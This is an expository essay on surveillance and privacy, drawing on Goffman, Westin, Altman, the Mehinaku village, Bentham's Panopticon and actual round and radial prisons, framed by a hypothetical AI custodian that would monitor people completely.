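# Total surveillance and the loss of private life: what complete monitoring by an AI custodian would remove

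## What backstage life is and how surveillance can be measured

Surveillance is the watching of people or the gathering of data about them. Many theorists include control in the definition, but the sociologist Gary Marx (2015), in the encyclopedia article *Surveillance Studies*, deliberately leaves it out because people also watch to protect someone or to be entertained. Total surveillance is the extreme case, in which the watcher misses nothing a person does. Even strict confinement has usually fallen short of this. Prisoners and asylum patients have kept a corner the guards could not see into, a note nobody read, or an hour of the night when nobody looked, and they have kept their thoughts private.

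Theories of what privacy is for differ on what a person loses when everything they do is observed, but all of them need a description of what people do when no one is watching and a way to measure how much surveillance a given arrangement involves.

### Front and back regions

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956), the sociologist Erving Goffman treated ordinary social life as a kind of theatre. People in company perform for one another as, for example, a competent doctor, a contented host or a busy clerk. Goffman called the place where a performance happens the front region. In the back region, or backstage, performers knowingly and routinely contradict the impression they give out front. They rehearse there, check their clothes for flaws, take aside the colleague who keeps getting it wrong, and rest from performing. This doesn't make them liars, because on Goffman's account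 a performer may believe completely in the part. Even a doctor who does believe in it needs somewhere to sit down and look tired.

Goffman's plainest example is a hotel kitchen. In a hotel he had studied on a Scottish island, the guests in the dining room met British middle-class manners, while in the kitchen the staff ate, dressed and talked like the local crofters (small tenant farmers). The maids and the managers fought over the doors between the two rooms. The maids wanted them open so they could carry trays more easily and see whether the guests were ready to be served. They already played the servant in front of the guests, so they had little to lose if a guest glanced in. The managers wanted the doors shut because the guests took them for middle-class people, and seeing their kitchen habits would have spoiled that impression. Goffman reports that hardly a day passed without somebody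 angrily banging the doors open or closed.

Some backstage behavior has little to do with impressing anyone, and even a person with no secrets would have reason to want a door for it. Goffman suggests that toilet doors may have locks because the person inside has disarranged their clothing and stopped controlling their expression, and could not quickly fix either if someone walked in. Sleepers also cannot compose their expression before a visitor sees them.

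Backstages also hide things that ought to come out. Goffman cites another researcher's account of a hospital ward where attendants told a newcomer on his first day not to "get caught" striking a patient, and to look busy when the supervisor made her rounds. The patients would have been safer with a supervisor who never left. It therefore matters whose backstage is closed, because closing it can be a loss to the people who used it and a gain to others in the same building.

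### Backstage to whom?

A backstage exists only relative to an audience. A restaurant kitchen is backstage to the diners, but the cooks work there under each other's eyes, and a new cook may try hard to look competent. Goffman notes that teammates can hardly keep up in front of each other the show they put on for outsiders, and that this forces on them a familiarity he calls "intimacy without warmth". They may still put on a different show for each other, of self-respect or of loyalty to the team. A cook who wants to be out of his colleagues' sight has to leave the kitchen, and if he goes into the yard, the neighbours can see him.

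Whether a person has a backstage therefore depends on the audience. If the hotel's owner puts a camera in the kitchen and watches from an office, the kitchen becomes a front region for the owner but remains backstage for the diners, who see no more than before. Conversely, a prisoner in a crowded cell may be out of the guards' sight for hours but never out of his cellmates'.

People normally rely on walls to know which audience is present, but cameras and microphones make walls a less reliable guide. Goffman saw this problem early in broadcasting studios, where backstage is anywhere out of the camera's view and out of range of live microphones. An announcer whose face was out of the picture might hold the sponsor's product up to the camera with one hand and hold his nose with the other. Professionals told cautionary tales about colleagues who did this sort of thing on the air. To those colleagues,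 the studio looked the same whether the switch was on or off.

### Privacy, solitude, secrecy and anonymity

Privacy is control over who can observe, reach or know about oneself. It differs from being alone, though people often confuse the two. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, homes as well as public buildings have a two-way screen, the telescreen, which picks up any sound above a very low whisper, according to a passage Lyon quotes in *The Electronic Eye*. Winston Smith therefore has no privacy even when he is alone in his flat. The opposite case, privacy in company, is more ordinary. Goffman observes that army officers show a united front before enlisted men, but may criticise one another violently once the men, the audience that matters to them, have gone.

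A person with enough authority can have privacy without walls. Queen Victoria required anyone who saw her driving her pony-cart in the palace grounds to turn their head or walk another way, and statesmen sometimes had to jump behind the shrubbery. People in custody, by contrast, get only the seclusion that their keepers allow or overlook.

Secrecy is the deliberate hiding of a particular fact. People can want privacy without having a secret, as they do in the bathroom, where everyone already knows what happens. Anonymity means that others can see a person but can't tell who it is, as with a shopper in a strange city. Marx points out that it is harder to intrude on people who can't be reached by name or location, so anonymity often helps to secure the other kinds of privacy. Inmates seldom have anonymity, because their keepers hold a file on each of them and know where each one sleeps.

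Marx also distinguishes the rules about information from what actually happens to it. Politicians' telephone calls are legally protected but sometimes become public anyway. Violence against a child or spouse has no right to such protection, yet it may stay unknown for years because it happens inside a home. Surveillance can even protect privacy, as when a database logs everyone who opens a medical file. A rule that forbids guards to look is therefore different from a place where they cannot see, and counting the rules would be a poor way to measure how much watching goes on.

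### Seven questions to ask of any watcher

There have been earlier attempts at a scale. The sociologist James Rule, as Lyon recounts, began from an imagined "total surveillance society" and argued that only the limits of the available "surveillance capacities" kept real societies short of it. Marx divides a surveillance operation into seven stages, which run from the choice of a tool and of the people to watch, through collection, analysis and interpretation, to the use of the results and what he calls "data fate". His stages follow an operation through time. To compare how far different operations reach, one can ask:

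1. Which places does the watching cover?
2. Which hours?
3. Which channels does it use (sight, sound, messages, signals from the body such as a pulse)?
4. How much of the material does anyone, or any machine, examine?
5. How long does the record last?
6. How well does the watcher understand it?
7. What can the watcher do with it?

The list does not include the choice of whom to watch because the keepers of a prison or a locked ward have already made that choice.

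An ordinary camera over the till in a corner shop covers the till and the nearest aisle, but not the storeroom or the street. It records day and night, without sound, and collects no messages or pulse readings. It therefore watches a very small place fairly thoroughly, through one channel. The camera does badly on the fourth question, because the owner checks the recording only when money is missing. She may look at ten minutes out of about seven hundred hours a month, and the recorder overwrites old footage after thirty days. When she does look, she sees a man put his hand inside his coat, and he may be hiding a bottle or reaching for his phone. If she decides it was a bottle, she can ban him from the shop or ring the police, but she has no say in where he sleeps or whether he eats.

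The answers cannot simply be added up, because a very low answer to one question can cancel high answers to the others. Cameras running in every room at every hour give the watcher almost no information if no person or program ever examines the pictures. Marx calls the gap between what a system could do and what its operators do with it "surveillance slack". The storeroom is private because it is outside the camera's coverage. At the till, where the camera records everyone, whatever privacy people still have from the owner comes mostly from slack, because she could watch all seven hundred hours but has a shop to run.

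Technology or law can change one answer without changing the others. Darkness once made people hard to watch for many hours of the day. The authorities had no device for seeing in the dark, so the "Lantern Laws", which Marx cites, forbade enslaved people to be out at night unless they carried a light. The fifth answer has changed a great deal because storage became cheap. An openDemocracy article from the MySpace era estimated that a year of one person's telephone calls would take up five gigabytes, and a sound and video record of everything that person said or did in the year about 700. An ordinary desktop drive now holds several times as much. The sixth answer does not necessarily rise with the others because, as Marx remarks, a watcher who knows more may end up with new questions and less certainty.

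All seven questions are about the watcher, and the customer in the shop can answer hardly any of them. She sees a lens and behaves according to what she supposes is behind it, which may be far more than there is. Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, an eighteenth-century plan for a prison with an unseen inspector at its centre, depended on this difference between supposed and actual watching. Measuring surveillance therefore requires evidence of what people believe about the watching as well as facts about the equipment.

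Orwell's telescreen is the usual emblem of total surveillance, but judged by these questions, its coverage has gaps. It sees only what is in front of it and misses a low enough whisper. Nobody in the novel can tell whether anyone is examining the picture at a given moment, so some of the time perhaps nobody is. Lyon notes that the regime also largely leaves the "proles", 85 per cent of the population, to themselves. He observes too that Winston finally gives in when his captors confront him with rats, not when the state invades his privacy. The state had watched him for a long time by then, and the threat that broke him is an answer to the seventh question.

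None of this determines when surveillance is wrong. Marx wrote ethical questions for each of his stages, but he meant them for adults with full citizens' rights in a democracy. He thinks the discussion should be somewhat different for prisoners and people who depend on others' care.

### Total institutions and the AI custodian

A total institution is a place where people live and work under one authority, cut off from the wider society. Goffman set out the idea in *Asylums* (1961), and his examples include prisons, mental hospitals, barracks, ships, boarding schools and monasteries.

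Living under a single authority limits backstage life. Most people sleep, work and play in different places and answer to different people in each, so they can get away from one audience by going home. An inmate has the same staff over him at work and in bed, so he can be backstage only where or when they watch less closely, such as in the loosely supervised spots that Goffman called free places.

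"Total" overstates how closed some of these places were. For *Erving Goffman's Asylums and Institutional Culture in the Mid-twentieth-century United States* (2013), Matthew Gambino examined the records of St. Elizabeths, the Washington hospital where Goffman did his fieldwork. He found that patients there published two newspapers and elected officers to represent their wards. Goffman knew of such activities but saw them mostly as further means of staff control. Gambino, a psychiatrist, thinks Goffman underrated what they meant to the patients who took part, and notes that *Asylums* never quotes a patient directly. He also grants that these opportunities did not reach everyone in the hospital, and that most public asylums of the period remained highly restrictive.

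An AI custodian is an AI system that provides for people and controls their living conditions, and that they cannot remove. No such system exists, so findings from prisons, hospitals and experiments can inform an argument about one, but they are not evidence of how it would behave.

Complete monitoring is observation that covers every place, moment and channel, with a record that is always examined and never erased. This definition sets the first five answers at their maximum but leaves the last two open, because a watcher could record and examine everything about a person and still misread most of it, or understand it all and have no power to act. The definition of a custodian settles only the seventh answer, at a very high level, since whoever controls the food, the heating and the doors can act on anything they learn. A custodian might still leave some rooms unwatched, even if it could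 watch them all.

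## Whether privacy is a psychological need

If privacy is a psychological need, complete monitoring would harm almost everyone who lived under it, including people who said they didn't mind. If it is only a preference, people with good food and kind treatment might be uncomfortable for a few weeks but suffer no lasting harm. Psychologists had detailed theories of what privacy does for people well before anyone had much evidence about whether it is a need or a preference.

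### Westin's states and Altman's adjustments

Most later work starts from *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), by the American legal scholar Alan Westin. It describes four states of privacy: solitude, intimacy, anonymity and reserve (listed again in Westin's 2003 *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*). In solitude, nobody else is there to observe. In intimacy, a couple or small group shuts other people out so that its members can be open with each other. A shopper in an unfamiliar city has anonymity. Reserve means holding something back in company, and it depends partly on others being tactful enough not to press.

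Westin also described four functions of privacy. It protects autonomy, because a person can try out an opinion before having to defend it. It allows emotional release, which is roughly what Goffman's hotel staff got from their kitchen. It gives people time for self-evaluation, to go over what has happened and decide what to do about it. It also protects communication, so a patient can tell a doctor something without an employer hearing. Someone could lose one of these functions and keep the others, since a locked bathroom allows emotional release but doesn't help a person talk to a lawyer in confidence.

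People often cite Westin for the idea that privacy is control over personal information. The legal scholar Lisa Austin objects in *Re-reading Westin* that this leaves out most of his account. In that account, people want privacy but also want to disclose things and take part in social life, and they keep adjusting the balance under pressure from social norms, their surroundings and other people's curiosity.

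The psychologist Irwin Altman centred his theory on how people adjust their privacy, and applied it to different cultures in *Privacy Regulation* (1977). On his account, the level of privacy a person wants changes from hour to hour, and privacy works well when the level they get matches it. A person can therefore have too much privacy as well as too little.

Suppose a nurse comes home from a long shift to a flat she shares with two friends, and we rate her contact with others on an invented scale from 0, where nobody can reach her, to 10, where everybody can. This evening she wants about 2, but her friends are cooking and want to hear about her day, so she gets 6. She has less privacy than she wants and feels crowded. She tells them she's tired, goes to her room and shuts the door. Her friends know what a shut door means, and contact falls to 2. On Sunday they are away, and she wants 6 but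 gets 0. Now she has more privacy than she wants, so she rings her sister and goes out to a café. She has used words, a physical barrier and a shared custom about doors to regulate contact, raising it as well as lowering it.

If someone then puts a camera in her room that she can't switch off, her achieved privacy stays below the desired level even with the door shut, unless she comes to want less privacy. Altman's account allows for that change, which makes harm difficult to measure. After a year, a nurse who has given up wanting to be unobserved may answer a questionnaire the same way as one who has got her privacy back.

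### What would count as a need

The psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary addressed a similar question about companionship in *The Need to Belong* (1995), which argued that people need lasting relationships. To make the claim testable, they set out nine criteria for a fundamental motivation. They distinguished needs from wants by what happens to people who go without. An unmet want causes passing distress, while an unmet need causes pathology in the body, mind or behaviour. They also named findings that would refute their claim, such as many people living happy and healthy lives in isolation.

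The claim that privacy is a need would likewise be refuted if many people lived happily and in good health while others observed everything they did. Three of the criteria apply easily to privacy: people in all cultures should seek it, suffer lasting harm without it, and try harder to get it when it is scarce. Baumeister and Leary add that this effort should ease off once people have enough, which fits Altman's account well.

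Privacy has more trouble meeting another of their criteria, that a fundamental motive must not derive from some other motive. They admit that this is hard to establish even for belonging. A man who hides an affair may simply want to keep his wife, and a clerk who hides a mistake wants to keep her job. If people avoid observation only because it can lead to punishment or rejection, then privacy is a means to safety and belonging. In that case, a watcher that everyone rightly trusted never to punish or despise them would take away nothing they needed.

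### Evidence from different cultures

Altman compared ethnographic accounts of many societies, including those that seemed to have the most and the least privacy. He concluded that all of them regulate privacy, each by its own means. Javanese families, for example, lived in unfenced houses but kept people at a distance through etiquette and hid their feelings. The Ngadju Dayaks of Borneo shared multifamily dwellings, but families slept in separate areas, ate at different times and had strong norms against intrusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Margaret Mead and other anthropologists with showing that cultures also protect privacy through seclusion and secret ceremonies.

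This is good evidence that people everywhere put some limits on access to themselves. It is weaker evidence that privacy is a need, because the category is so wide. If putting up a wall, keeping a polite face and eating at a different hour all count as privacy regulation, it is hard to imagine a society without it. Westin extended the claim to animals, where the breadth of the category is a bigger problem. *The Concept Privacy and Its Biological Basis* (1977) counts both withdrawing from other members of the species and misleading a rival as privacy, but concludes that the costs and benefits differ so much between species that generalisations are unlikely to be useful.

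In a comparison published in 1998, Patricia Newell surveyed people in Ireland, Senegal and the United States. They did not all define privacy in the same way, but they tended to describe a temporary condition that did them good. Newell distinguished two functions of privacy, "system maintenance" (roughly, recovery) and "system development" (growth). In *More Than Defense in Daily Experience of Privacy*, Lombardi and Ciceri later asked 180 people aged between 18 and 50 for their own accounts of privacy, and found both functions as well as defence against social threats. So people value privacy for more than hiding from punishment, which counts somewhat against the idea that it is only a means to safety. But these accounts don't show that privacy is a need, since people also speak warmly of things they can do without, such as holidays.

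Surveys about the internet are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. *International Differences in Information Privacy Concerns*, which used a sample from 38 countries, found that concern varied with cultural values and declined as people gained experience online. Experienced users may have learned that little harm follows, or they may have grown used to the harm. The survey measured concern about personal data, and most respondents still had places where no one could watch them.

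### Harm, and the trouble with studies of solitude

The most direct evidence of harm comes from an interview survey of 1,279 randomly selected people in seven New Zealand cities. *Privacy and psychosomatic stress* (Webb, 1978) tested the belief that too little privacy is stressful, which Webb called widely accepted but unsubstantiated. People who felt they lacked privacy reported more psychosomatic stress, though the strength of the link depended on the measure of stress and the respondent's sex. It is unclear whether the lack of privacy caused the stress. People under stress may find the same neighbours more intrusive, and a cramped, noisy flat could make people feel both stressed and short of privacy without anyone watching them.

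Experiments have mostly studied solitude. In *Solitude as an Approach to Affective Self-Regulation* (2018), Thuy-vy Nguyen, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci found that a short time alone lowered people's strong emotions, both pleasant ones like excitement and unpleasant ones like anxiety. This did not happen when people spent the time with someone else. For *Balance Between Solitude and Socializing* (2023), Netta Weinstein and colleagues had 178 adults keep diaries for three weeks. On days with more time alone, people felt less stress and less pressure to behave in a particular way, but they were lonelier and less satisfied with the day. Loneliness was less of a problem when they had chosen to be alone.

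These studies can't isolate the effect of being unobserved, because people who are unobserved are usually also without company. When a companion leaves the room, the person who stays behind no longer has anyone to talk to, be polite to or be seen by, and any of these changes might explain the calm that follows. To separate them, an experimenter would have to compare people who are alone and unobserved with people who are equally alone but know that somebody is watching through a camera. Strict isolation in prison doesn't settle the question either, because the prisoner loses company while the guards keep watching, and a decline in his health could come from the lack of company or from being watched.

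Nguyen and her colleagues also found that solitude relaxed people when they had chosen it. This fits Altman's account of privacy, which centers on control over access. It also fits Ryan and Deci's theory, which treats autonomy as a basic need. On their view, a person might benefit from controlling a door in much the same way as from controlling a work schedule. The evidence so far doesn't show whether control over being seen has any special importance.

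There is clearer evidence that people seek privacy harder when they have less of it. In *Survival in Auschwitz*, Primo Levi still wants solitude while starving, and Smith's *Privacy and Private States* quotes his remark that solitude in a camp was "more precious and rare than bread". Prisoners in ordinary jails also report a need for privacy, and members of Finnish households who agreed to constant recording at home changed their behavior to keep some of it. Such effort shows that people want privacy badly. But a smoker without cigarettes makes a similar effort, so the case that privacy is a need still depends on evidence that lacking it causes harm.

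### A village where almost everything is visible

The Mehinaku, a people of the Upper Xingu in central Brazil, are the usual test case because they seem to manage with almost no privacy. In *Mehinaku* (1977), the anthropologist Thomas Gregor applied Goffman's theatrical analysis to them and described their village as a natural theatre in the round. Its houses stand in a circle around an open plaza. According to an encyclopedia entry on the Mehinaku, each house is a windowless thatched building about 30 metres long with no inner walls, where several families hang their hammocks from shared posts. There were only around 75 Mehinaku in the early 1960s and about 135 in 1989, so they all knew each other.

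Leaving the plaza did not necessarily give a villager privacy. According to an article in Intercontinental Cry, an outlet that covers Indigenous peoples, villagers could recognise one another's footprints and even draw them from memory, so they could work out where an absent person had gone, and the news spread through gossip. The article concludes that the Mehinaku have "no provision for privacy", but other accounts of them contradict this.

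In *Privacy: A Cultural View* (1971), John Roberts and Gregor described secret paths and clearings in the surrounding woods, where lovers met and people could get away from the village. Inside the houses, each family had its own space around its fire, and the community punished people who intruded on it. The anthropologist Alcida Ramos, in her review *Mehinaku: entre encenação e estrutura*, sees an important difference in the clearings, where couples had to rely on luck because anyone who stumbled on them faced no penalty or criticism. She also notes that children took care to hide their games from adults.

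The villagers also avoided saying some of what they knew. Theft was common, and the victim usually gossiped about it without confronting the thief. If the loss was serious, he might make a speech in the plaza, but he would not name the person he suspected, because the Mehinaku considered a public accusation a worse offence than the theft. A thief could therefore cross the plaza unchallenged even if half the village knew what he had done. This is close to what Westin meant by reserve, although the villagers kept silent only in public. The men also shared a backstage, the men's house, which women could not enter. There they joked and dropped the respect they owed to older relatives and in-laws.

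The most striking custom is seclusion, in which adolescent boys and girls went to live behind a partition in the house, where they had to speak softly and stay indoors during daylight. The encyclopedia entry says this lasted several years, while Ramos, citing Gregor's book, gives a range of one month to three years for seclusion in general. Gregor explained the custom by arguing that constant engagement with others has a "deselfing" effect, and that people have a psychological need for some social separation to remain aware of themselves as distinct.

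Ramos doubts that isolation is a psychological need for the Mehinaku, since they prize sociability. She would rather have Gregor explain seclusion by its place in their society. The villagers' own reasons support her view, since they say that seclusion makes a young person strong, handsome and productive. Although seclusion hid adolescents from most of the village, it does not look much like privacy in the sense of control over access. They had to go in, their parents taught them crafts while they were there, and the Mehinaku believed that a spirit called the master of the medicines watched over them the whole time.

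The village refutes the strong claim that people need rooms of their own and long daily stretches out of sight, but not the weaker claim that they need some control over who reaches them. The Mehinaku kept several means of control even though their architecture gave them hardly any. Many of these uses, though, have obvious motives other than privacy. Gregor describes villagers who ingeniously covered up affairs and thefts while advertising their good citizenship, and anyone with a reputation to lose might do the same. To show a need, someone would have to find that Mehinaku who had lost the clearings and the family fires became ill or disturbed as a result, and nobody appears to have made such a comparison.

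Gregor's book may also be missing some of what the villagers hid best. He learned a good deal about affairs and other hidden matters, and he thought being an outsider helped because his presence embarrassed people less. Ramos replies that Gregor was at least part of the audience for the villagers' performance, and complains that he never explains how he got backstage.

The village was also much less closely watched than it sounds. Neighbours knew roughly where a person was but had no recording of what he did there, and people could go unobserved in the clearings. A Mehinaku could also watch his neighbours in return, and could do to them most of what they could do to him. Even chiefs had no power to coerce anyone, and fear of witchcraft made them careful not to provoke people.

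### The philosophers' arguments

Privacy could be valuable even if nobody fell ill without it, and several philosophers have argued that it is. James Rachels, in *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975), held that people need to control access to themselves to keep different kinds of relationship. Two close friends talk differently once an acquaintance sits down with them. If the acquaintance never left, they would have to behave like acquaintances or treat him as a close friend. Charles Fried, in *Privacy* (1968), put more emphasis on information. He thought that love and friendship involve sharing parts of oneself that others do not get, and he called privacy the "moral capital" that people spend in doing so. He gave the example of a scheme to release offenders on condition that they wore a monitoring device. A man wearing one could confide in a friend, but whoever was monitoring him would hear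 it too, so he would have nothing to share with the friend alone.

The Mehinaku are a problem for Fried's argument, because villagers know a great deal about each other and still have marriages, and a husband may affectionately call his wife "my little hammock". Rachels's argument fits them better, because it is about conduct, and the same man does behave differently with his in-laws and in the men's house. But he does some of this in full view, by following rules about who may joke with whom. Control over access also protects bad relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Catharine MacKinnon's objection that privacy has shielded men who dominate and abuse women at home.

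Jeffrey Reiman argued in *Privacy, Intimacy, and Personhood* (1976) that intimacy depends on people caring about each other, not on scarce information. People may tell a psychoanalyst things they have never told a lover without becoming closer to the analyst than to the lover. Reiman proposed that privacy is a social ritual by which a group tells each member that his existence is his own. A child learns that his body and thoughts belong to him when others knock before entering and leave some of his thoughts alone. Reiman drew on Goffman's *Asylums* to describe what happens to people when an institution stops performing this ritual.

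Reiman's argument fits the village fairly well. A Mehinaku who stays away from another family's fire can probably still see it clearly from his hammock, but by staying away he acknowledges that the place is theirs. So a person might be watched by many people and keep what Reiman cares about, provided they respect limits. It is less clear how Reiman could object to a hidden camera that its victim never discovers, since a victim who notices no change in how others treat him still receives the message that his life is his own. Reiman could answer that the watcher has still denied the victim's ownership of his life. That would be a moral wrong, but a psychologist would find no effect to measure if the victim never detected it.

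## Bentham's Panopticon and the prisons built on it

Mehinaku villagers could see one another about equally well. In *Panopticon*, a series of letters written from Russia in 1787, the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham proposed a building in which only one side could see the other. He took the idea from his brother Samuel, who was about to put up such a building there. Bentham thought it would suit prisons, factories, hospitals, madhouses, schools and any other place where a few people have to watch many.

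### The design

The prison is a ring of cells around an open space, with the inspector's lodge in the middle. Each cell has a large window in the outer wall and only a light iron grating on the inner side, so daylight passes through the cell and the inspector can see the prisoner clearly. The partitions between cells extend a few feet past the gratings so that prisoners can't see each other. At night, lamps with reflectors outside the lodge light the cells. Bentham estimated that a building 100 feet across with four storeys of cells would hold 192 people.

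Hiding the inspector took more ingenuity. Blinds cover the lodge windows, but a prisoner might still make out a figure against the light from the windows on the far side. Bentham therefore divided the lodge into quarters with thin partitions, and left offset gaps in them instead of doors, because an open door would let light through. A tin tube runs from each cell to the lodge so that the inspector can speak to one prisoner without the others hearing. Without the tubes, the blinds would be much less useful, since prisoners who heard the inspector scolding someone across the building would know that he wasn't watching them.

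The prisoner has almost no place to be unobserved. Bentham allowed a slight screen at the privy for decency, but he wanted it placed so that nobody could hide "any forbidden enterprise" behind it.

Bentham also wanted people to watch the inspector. The head keeper could see his staff from the lodge as easily as the prisoners, so a guard who mistreated someone could not count on hiding it. A magistrate who visited an ordinary prison had to open the cells one by one, which gave the staff time to tidy up the worst of them and threaten the people inside. In the Panopticon he would see every cell on arrival. Bentham would have let in the public too, because he thought that even idle sightseers would make useful witnesses against a bad keeper. But a footnote adds that in some cases the prison might forbid all conversation between visitors and prisoners, which would keep prisoners from explaining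 to visitors why they looked thin or unwell.

### Half of one per cent

Bentham says in his first letter that the ideal would be to watch every person at every instant. Since this is impossible, he says the next best thing is for the prisoner always to have reason to believe that someone is watching and no way to check.

The prisoner knows that the inspector can look into his cell at any time and punishes the offences he sees. Because the prisoner cannot see into the lodge, he cannot tell when the inspector is watching him. If the likely punishment outweighs what he would gain by breaking a rule, he obeys. His situation looks the same to him every minute, so he behaves as if the inspector never looked away.

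Suppose one inspector looks into 200 cells in turn, for ten seconds each. A full round takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, and he sees each prisoner for 0.5 per cent of the time. Over a sixteen-hour day, that is just under five minutes per prisoner. If he looks into each cell for only five seconds, he returns about every 17 minutes but still sees each prisoner for the same share of the day.

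Whether the inspector catches an offence depends on how long it lasts. Digging through a wall takes days, so he is bound to look in before the prisoner finishes, which is why Bentham was reasonably confident about preventing escapes. If an offence takes one minute and the prisoner picks the moment blindly, the inspector will see it only 3.5 per cent of the time. If the prisoner could see the inspector going round in a fixed order, he would know that he had about half an hour unwatched after every look. The blinds prevent this by hiding the inspector's rounds, without requiring him to do any more watching.

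Uncertainty and the threat of punishment therefore have to control the prisoner for the other 99.5 per cent of the time. The inspector has a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing a very brief offence, such as a hand signal to another prisoner. A prisoner who weighed the odds coldly would give up the signal only if the penalty was more than 200 times as bad as the signal was worth to him. If he believed the chance was 20 per cent, a penalty just over five times as bad would be enough. Much milder penalties can therefore deter a prisoner who greatly overestimates how often he is watched.

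The prisoner can, however, test his belief. If the inspector saw one signal in five and always punished it, the prisoner would have about a 1 per cent chance of making twenty signals unpunished. If the inspector saw one in 200, the chance would be about 90 per cent. After twenty unpunished signals, the prisoner therefore has good grounds for thinking that he is not watched closely.

Bentham foresaw this, expecting prisoners to try small offences and then larger ones, and so learn how strict the inspection was. He therefore insisted that inspectors really watch each man for as much of the time as possible. He also wanted the head keeper to live in the lodge with a large family, who would look at the prisoners out of boredom, as people in towns look out of the window. Five people looking steadily would raise the 0.5 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

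The calculation slightly understates what an inspector can see, since he has half the cells in front of him when facing one way and would notice a fight without looking for it. It also assumes that attention is scarce, which may not be true of a machine. But one man in a lodge sees very few small, quiet offences, and the plan depends on the prisoners not finding this out.

### Foucault's reading

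The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the Panopticon famous again with *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He used it as the model for what he called disciplinary society, in which schools, factories, hospitals and barracks, as well as prisons, control people by keeping them visible. In his account, power in the Panopticon is visible and unverifiable, because the prisoner can always see the tower but can never tell whether anyone in it is watching him.

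Foucault drew a stronger conclusion than Bentham needed. He argued that prisoners take over the inspector's job and apply the rules to themselves, so surveillance affects them permanently even if they are watched only some of the time. On this view, it hardly matters who is in the tower or whether anyone is there. *Domesticity 'Behind Bars'* (Martinez-Millana and Cánovas Alcaraz, 2020) quotes a passage in which prisoners become the "bearers" of the power that holds them.

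A prisoner in the panopticon may obey because he thinks someone might catch him, in which case he will stop when he learns that the inspector's lodge is empty. Or he may have made the rules his own and keep obeying even then. Bentham's mechanism requires only the first kind of obedience. When Foucault writes that the watched person comes to police himself, readers often take him to mean the second, though much of his description would also fit a prisoner who was merely careful. The second kind is much worse for private life, because the prisoner would police himself even where the inspector couldn't see him.

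### Why so few builders copied the plan

Bentham never built his prison, and according to the New Statesman he received £23,000 in compensation. The design he revised in 1791 with the architect Willey Reveley had serious problems. It moved the guards from the central room into ring-shaped galleries around it. From any one spot in a gallery, a guard could see the whole of only one cell on each of two floors, and parts of the adjacent cells, so he had to keep walking. A prisoner standing at the front of his cell could see into twelve others on his floor. To prevent this, Bentham proposed painting a line on the floor and forbidding prisoners to cross it.

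When a guard saw an offence, Bentham expected a warning to be enough. If it wasn't, the guard had to come out of hiding, find a staircase and a bridge, and walk round to the cell in full view of everyone he had been spying on.

Builders around the world put up only a handful of round prisons like the Panopticon, but more than 300 on a radial plan, with straight wings of cells meeting at a central hall. Foucault wrote that in the 1830s the Panopticon became the architectural programme of most prison projects, which is wrong if he meant the actual plan. At Pentonville in London, which opened in 1842 and served as the model for many other prisons, officers in the central hall could see the cell doors and the guards patrolling the wings, but not the prisoners. To see a prisoner, a guard looked through a spyhole in a solid door.

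Radial prisons gave up constant watching, and a prisoner was out of sight for most of the day. But they still hid the watcher, arguably better than the round prisons did, because a man behind a solid door cannot see who is outside it. The round prisons mostly kept the constant view but left the watcher visible. The New Statesman notes that few of the prisons that took up Bentham's ideas tried to hide the observer, even after two-way mirrors would have made it practical.

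### The Dutch domes

The Netherlands built three domed prisons, at Arnhem and Breda in the 1880s and at Haarlem around 1900. 99% Invisible's *The Panopticon Effect* gives the reasons for the design: prisoners in a ring of cells would have little contact with each other, a priest could preach to all of them from the centre, and the prison would need fewer guards because the threat of constant surveillance would help keep order.

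The building at Arnhem did not allow that surveillance. As Martinez-Millana and Cánovas Alcaraz describe it, the prison had 208 cells on four levels around a covered courtyard 52 metres across, with a guard post in the centre. But the cells had brick fronts and wooden doors with peepholes, so a guard at the post could not see the men inside. To look into a cell he had to walk up to it, and with no gallery to hide him, prisoners could see him coming. Sermons failed as well because prisoners couldn't make out the words under the dome, and Arnhem and Breda both had to build separate churches.

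The domed prisons imposed solitary confinement, and some prisoners went mad. By the early 1930s, according to 99% Invisible, people had come to see that isolation wasn't rehabilitating anyone. The harm came from a lack of company rather than from being watched, since the men at Arnhem were out of the guards' sight for most of the day.

The prison gradually added work, sport and leisure, and let the men out of their cells. In 1979 the Dutch government asked the architect Rem Koolhaas whether the Arnhem building could last another fifty years. He found that the guards had turned the central post into their canteen. Prisoners now walked freely around the galleries and the ground floor, and watched the guards eat. *The panopticon prison as a “social condenser”* (2022), a second article by the same two researchers, adds that newer technology had by then made the watching post obsolete. Koolhaas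 remarked that the two principles the prison seemed to rest on, central surveillance and solitary confinement, had both been contested or reversed in less than a century.

The Arnhem prison closed in 2015, when the country had fewer prisoners and the building was expensive to maintain. The Week (2025) reports that all three domes closed within about a decade and are being put to new uses. Newer Dutch prisons, by contrast, have space for work and recreation and let prisoners keep up social contacts, according to the University of Groningen's (2012) presentation of a doctoral thesis on the country's judicial buildings.

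### Stateville and Presidio Modelo

Stateville, near Joliet, Illinois, came closer to Bentham's drawings in that its cells had barred fronts. A caption by the photographers DuBois and Goldberg (2002), in *Stateville Prison*, describes four round cell houses around a central mess hall, the first completed in 1919 and the other three in 1927. A guard in each house's central tower could see into the cells on every level.

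Prisoners at Stateville could also see the guard, because the tower was glazed. Paul Warren, a former inmate, wrote in 1953 that its designers had overlooked the fact that "the cons know all the time where the screw [guard] is". A prisoner could wait until the guard turned round instead of guessing whether anyone was watching. In terms of the calculation, Stateville kept the 0.5 per cent but gave back the half-hour of freedom that the blinds were supposed to take away.

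The best evidence about order at Stateville is in *Stateville* (1977), by the sociologist and legal scholar James B. Jacobs. The book covers half a century, including the years from 1936 to 1961, when Joseph Ragen was its powerful warden and the prison had the reputation of being the world's toughest. By the early 1970s the administration had lost much of its control to gangs, a guards' union and the courts. Jacobs attributes the change to American society, where marginalized groups, including prisoners, were claiming rights. The round houses had been there all along, so if the view from the tower had kept the men in order, it should have continued to do so after Ragen left.

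The state later demolished all but one of the round houses. When DuBois and Goldberg photographed the survivor in 2002, it held men segregated from the other prisoners and others awaiting trial or transfer. It closed in late 2016, according to BackStory's *Segment from Land of the Free?*

Cuba modelled its Presidio Modelo on Stateville but corrected the obvious fault by putting shutters on the guard towers, so that guards could watch the prisoners without being seen. Officials hoped that the men would behave if they thought somebody was probably watching, which is nearly identical to Bentham's theory.

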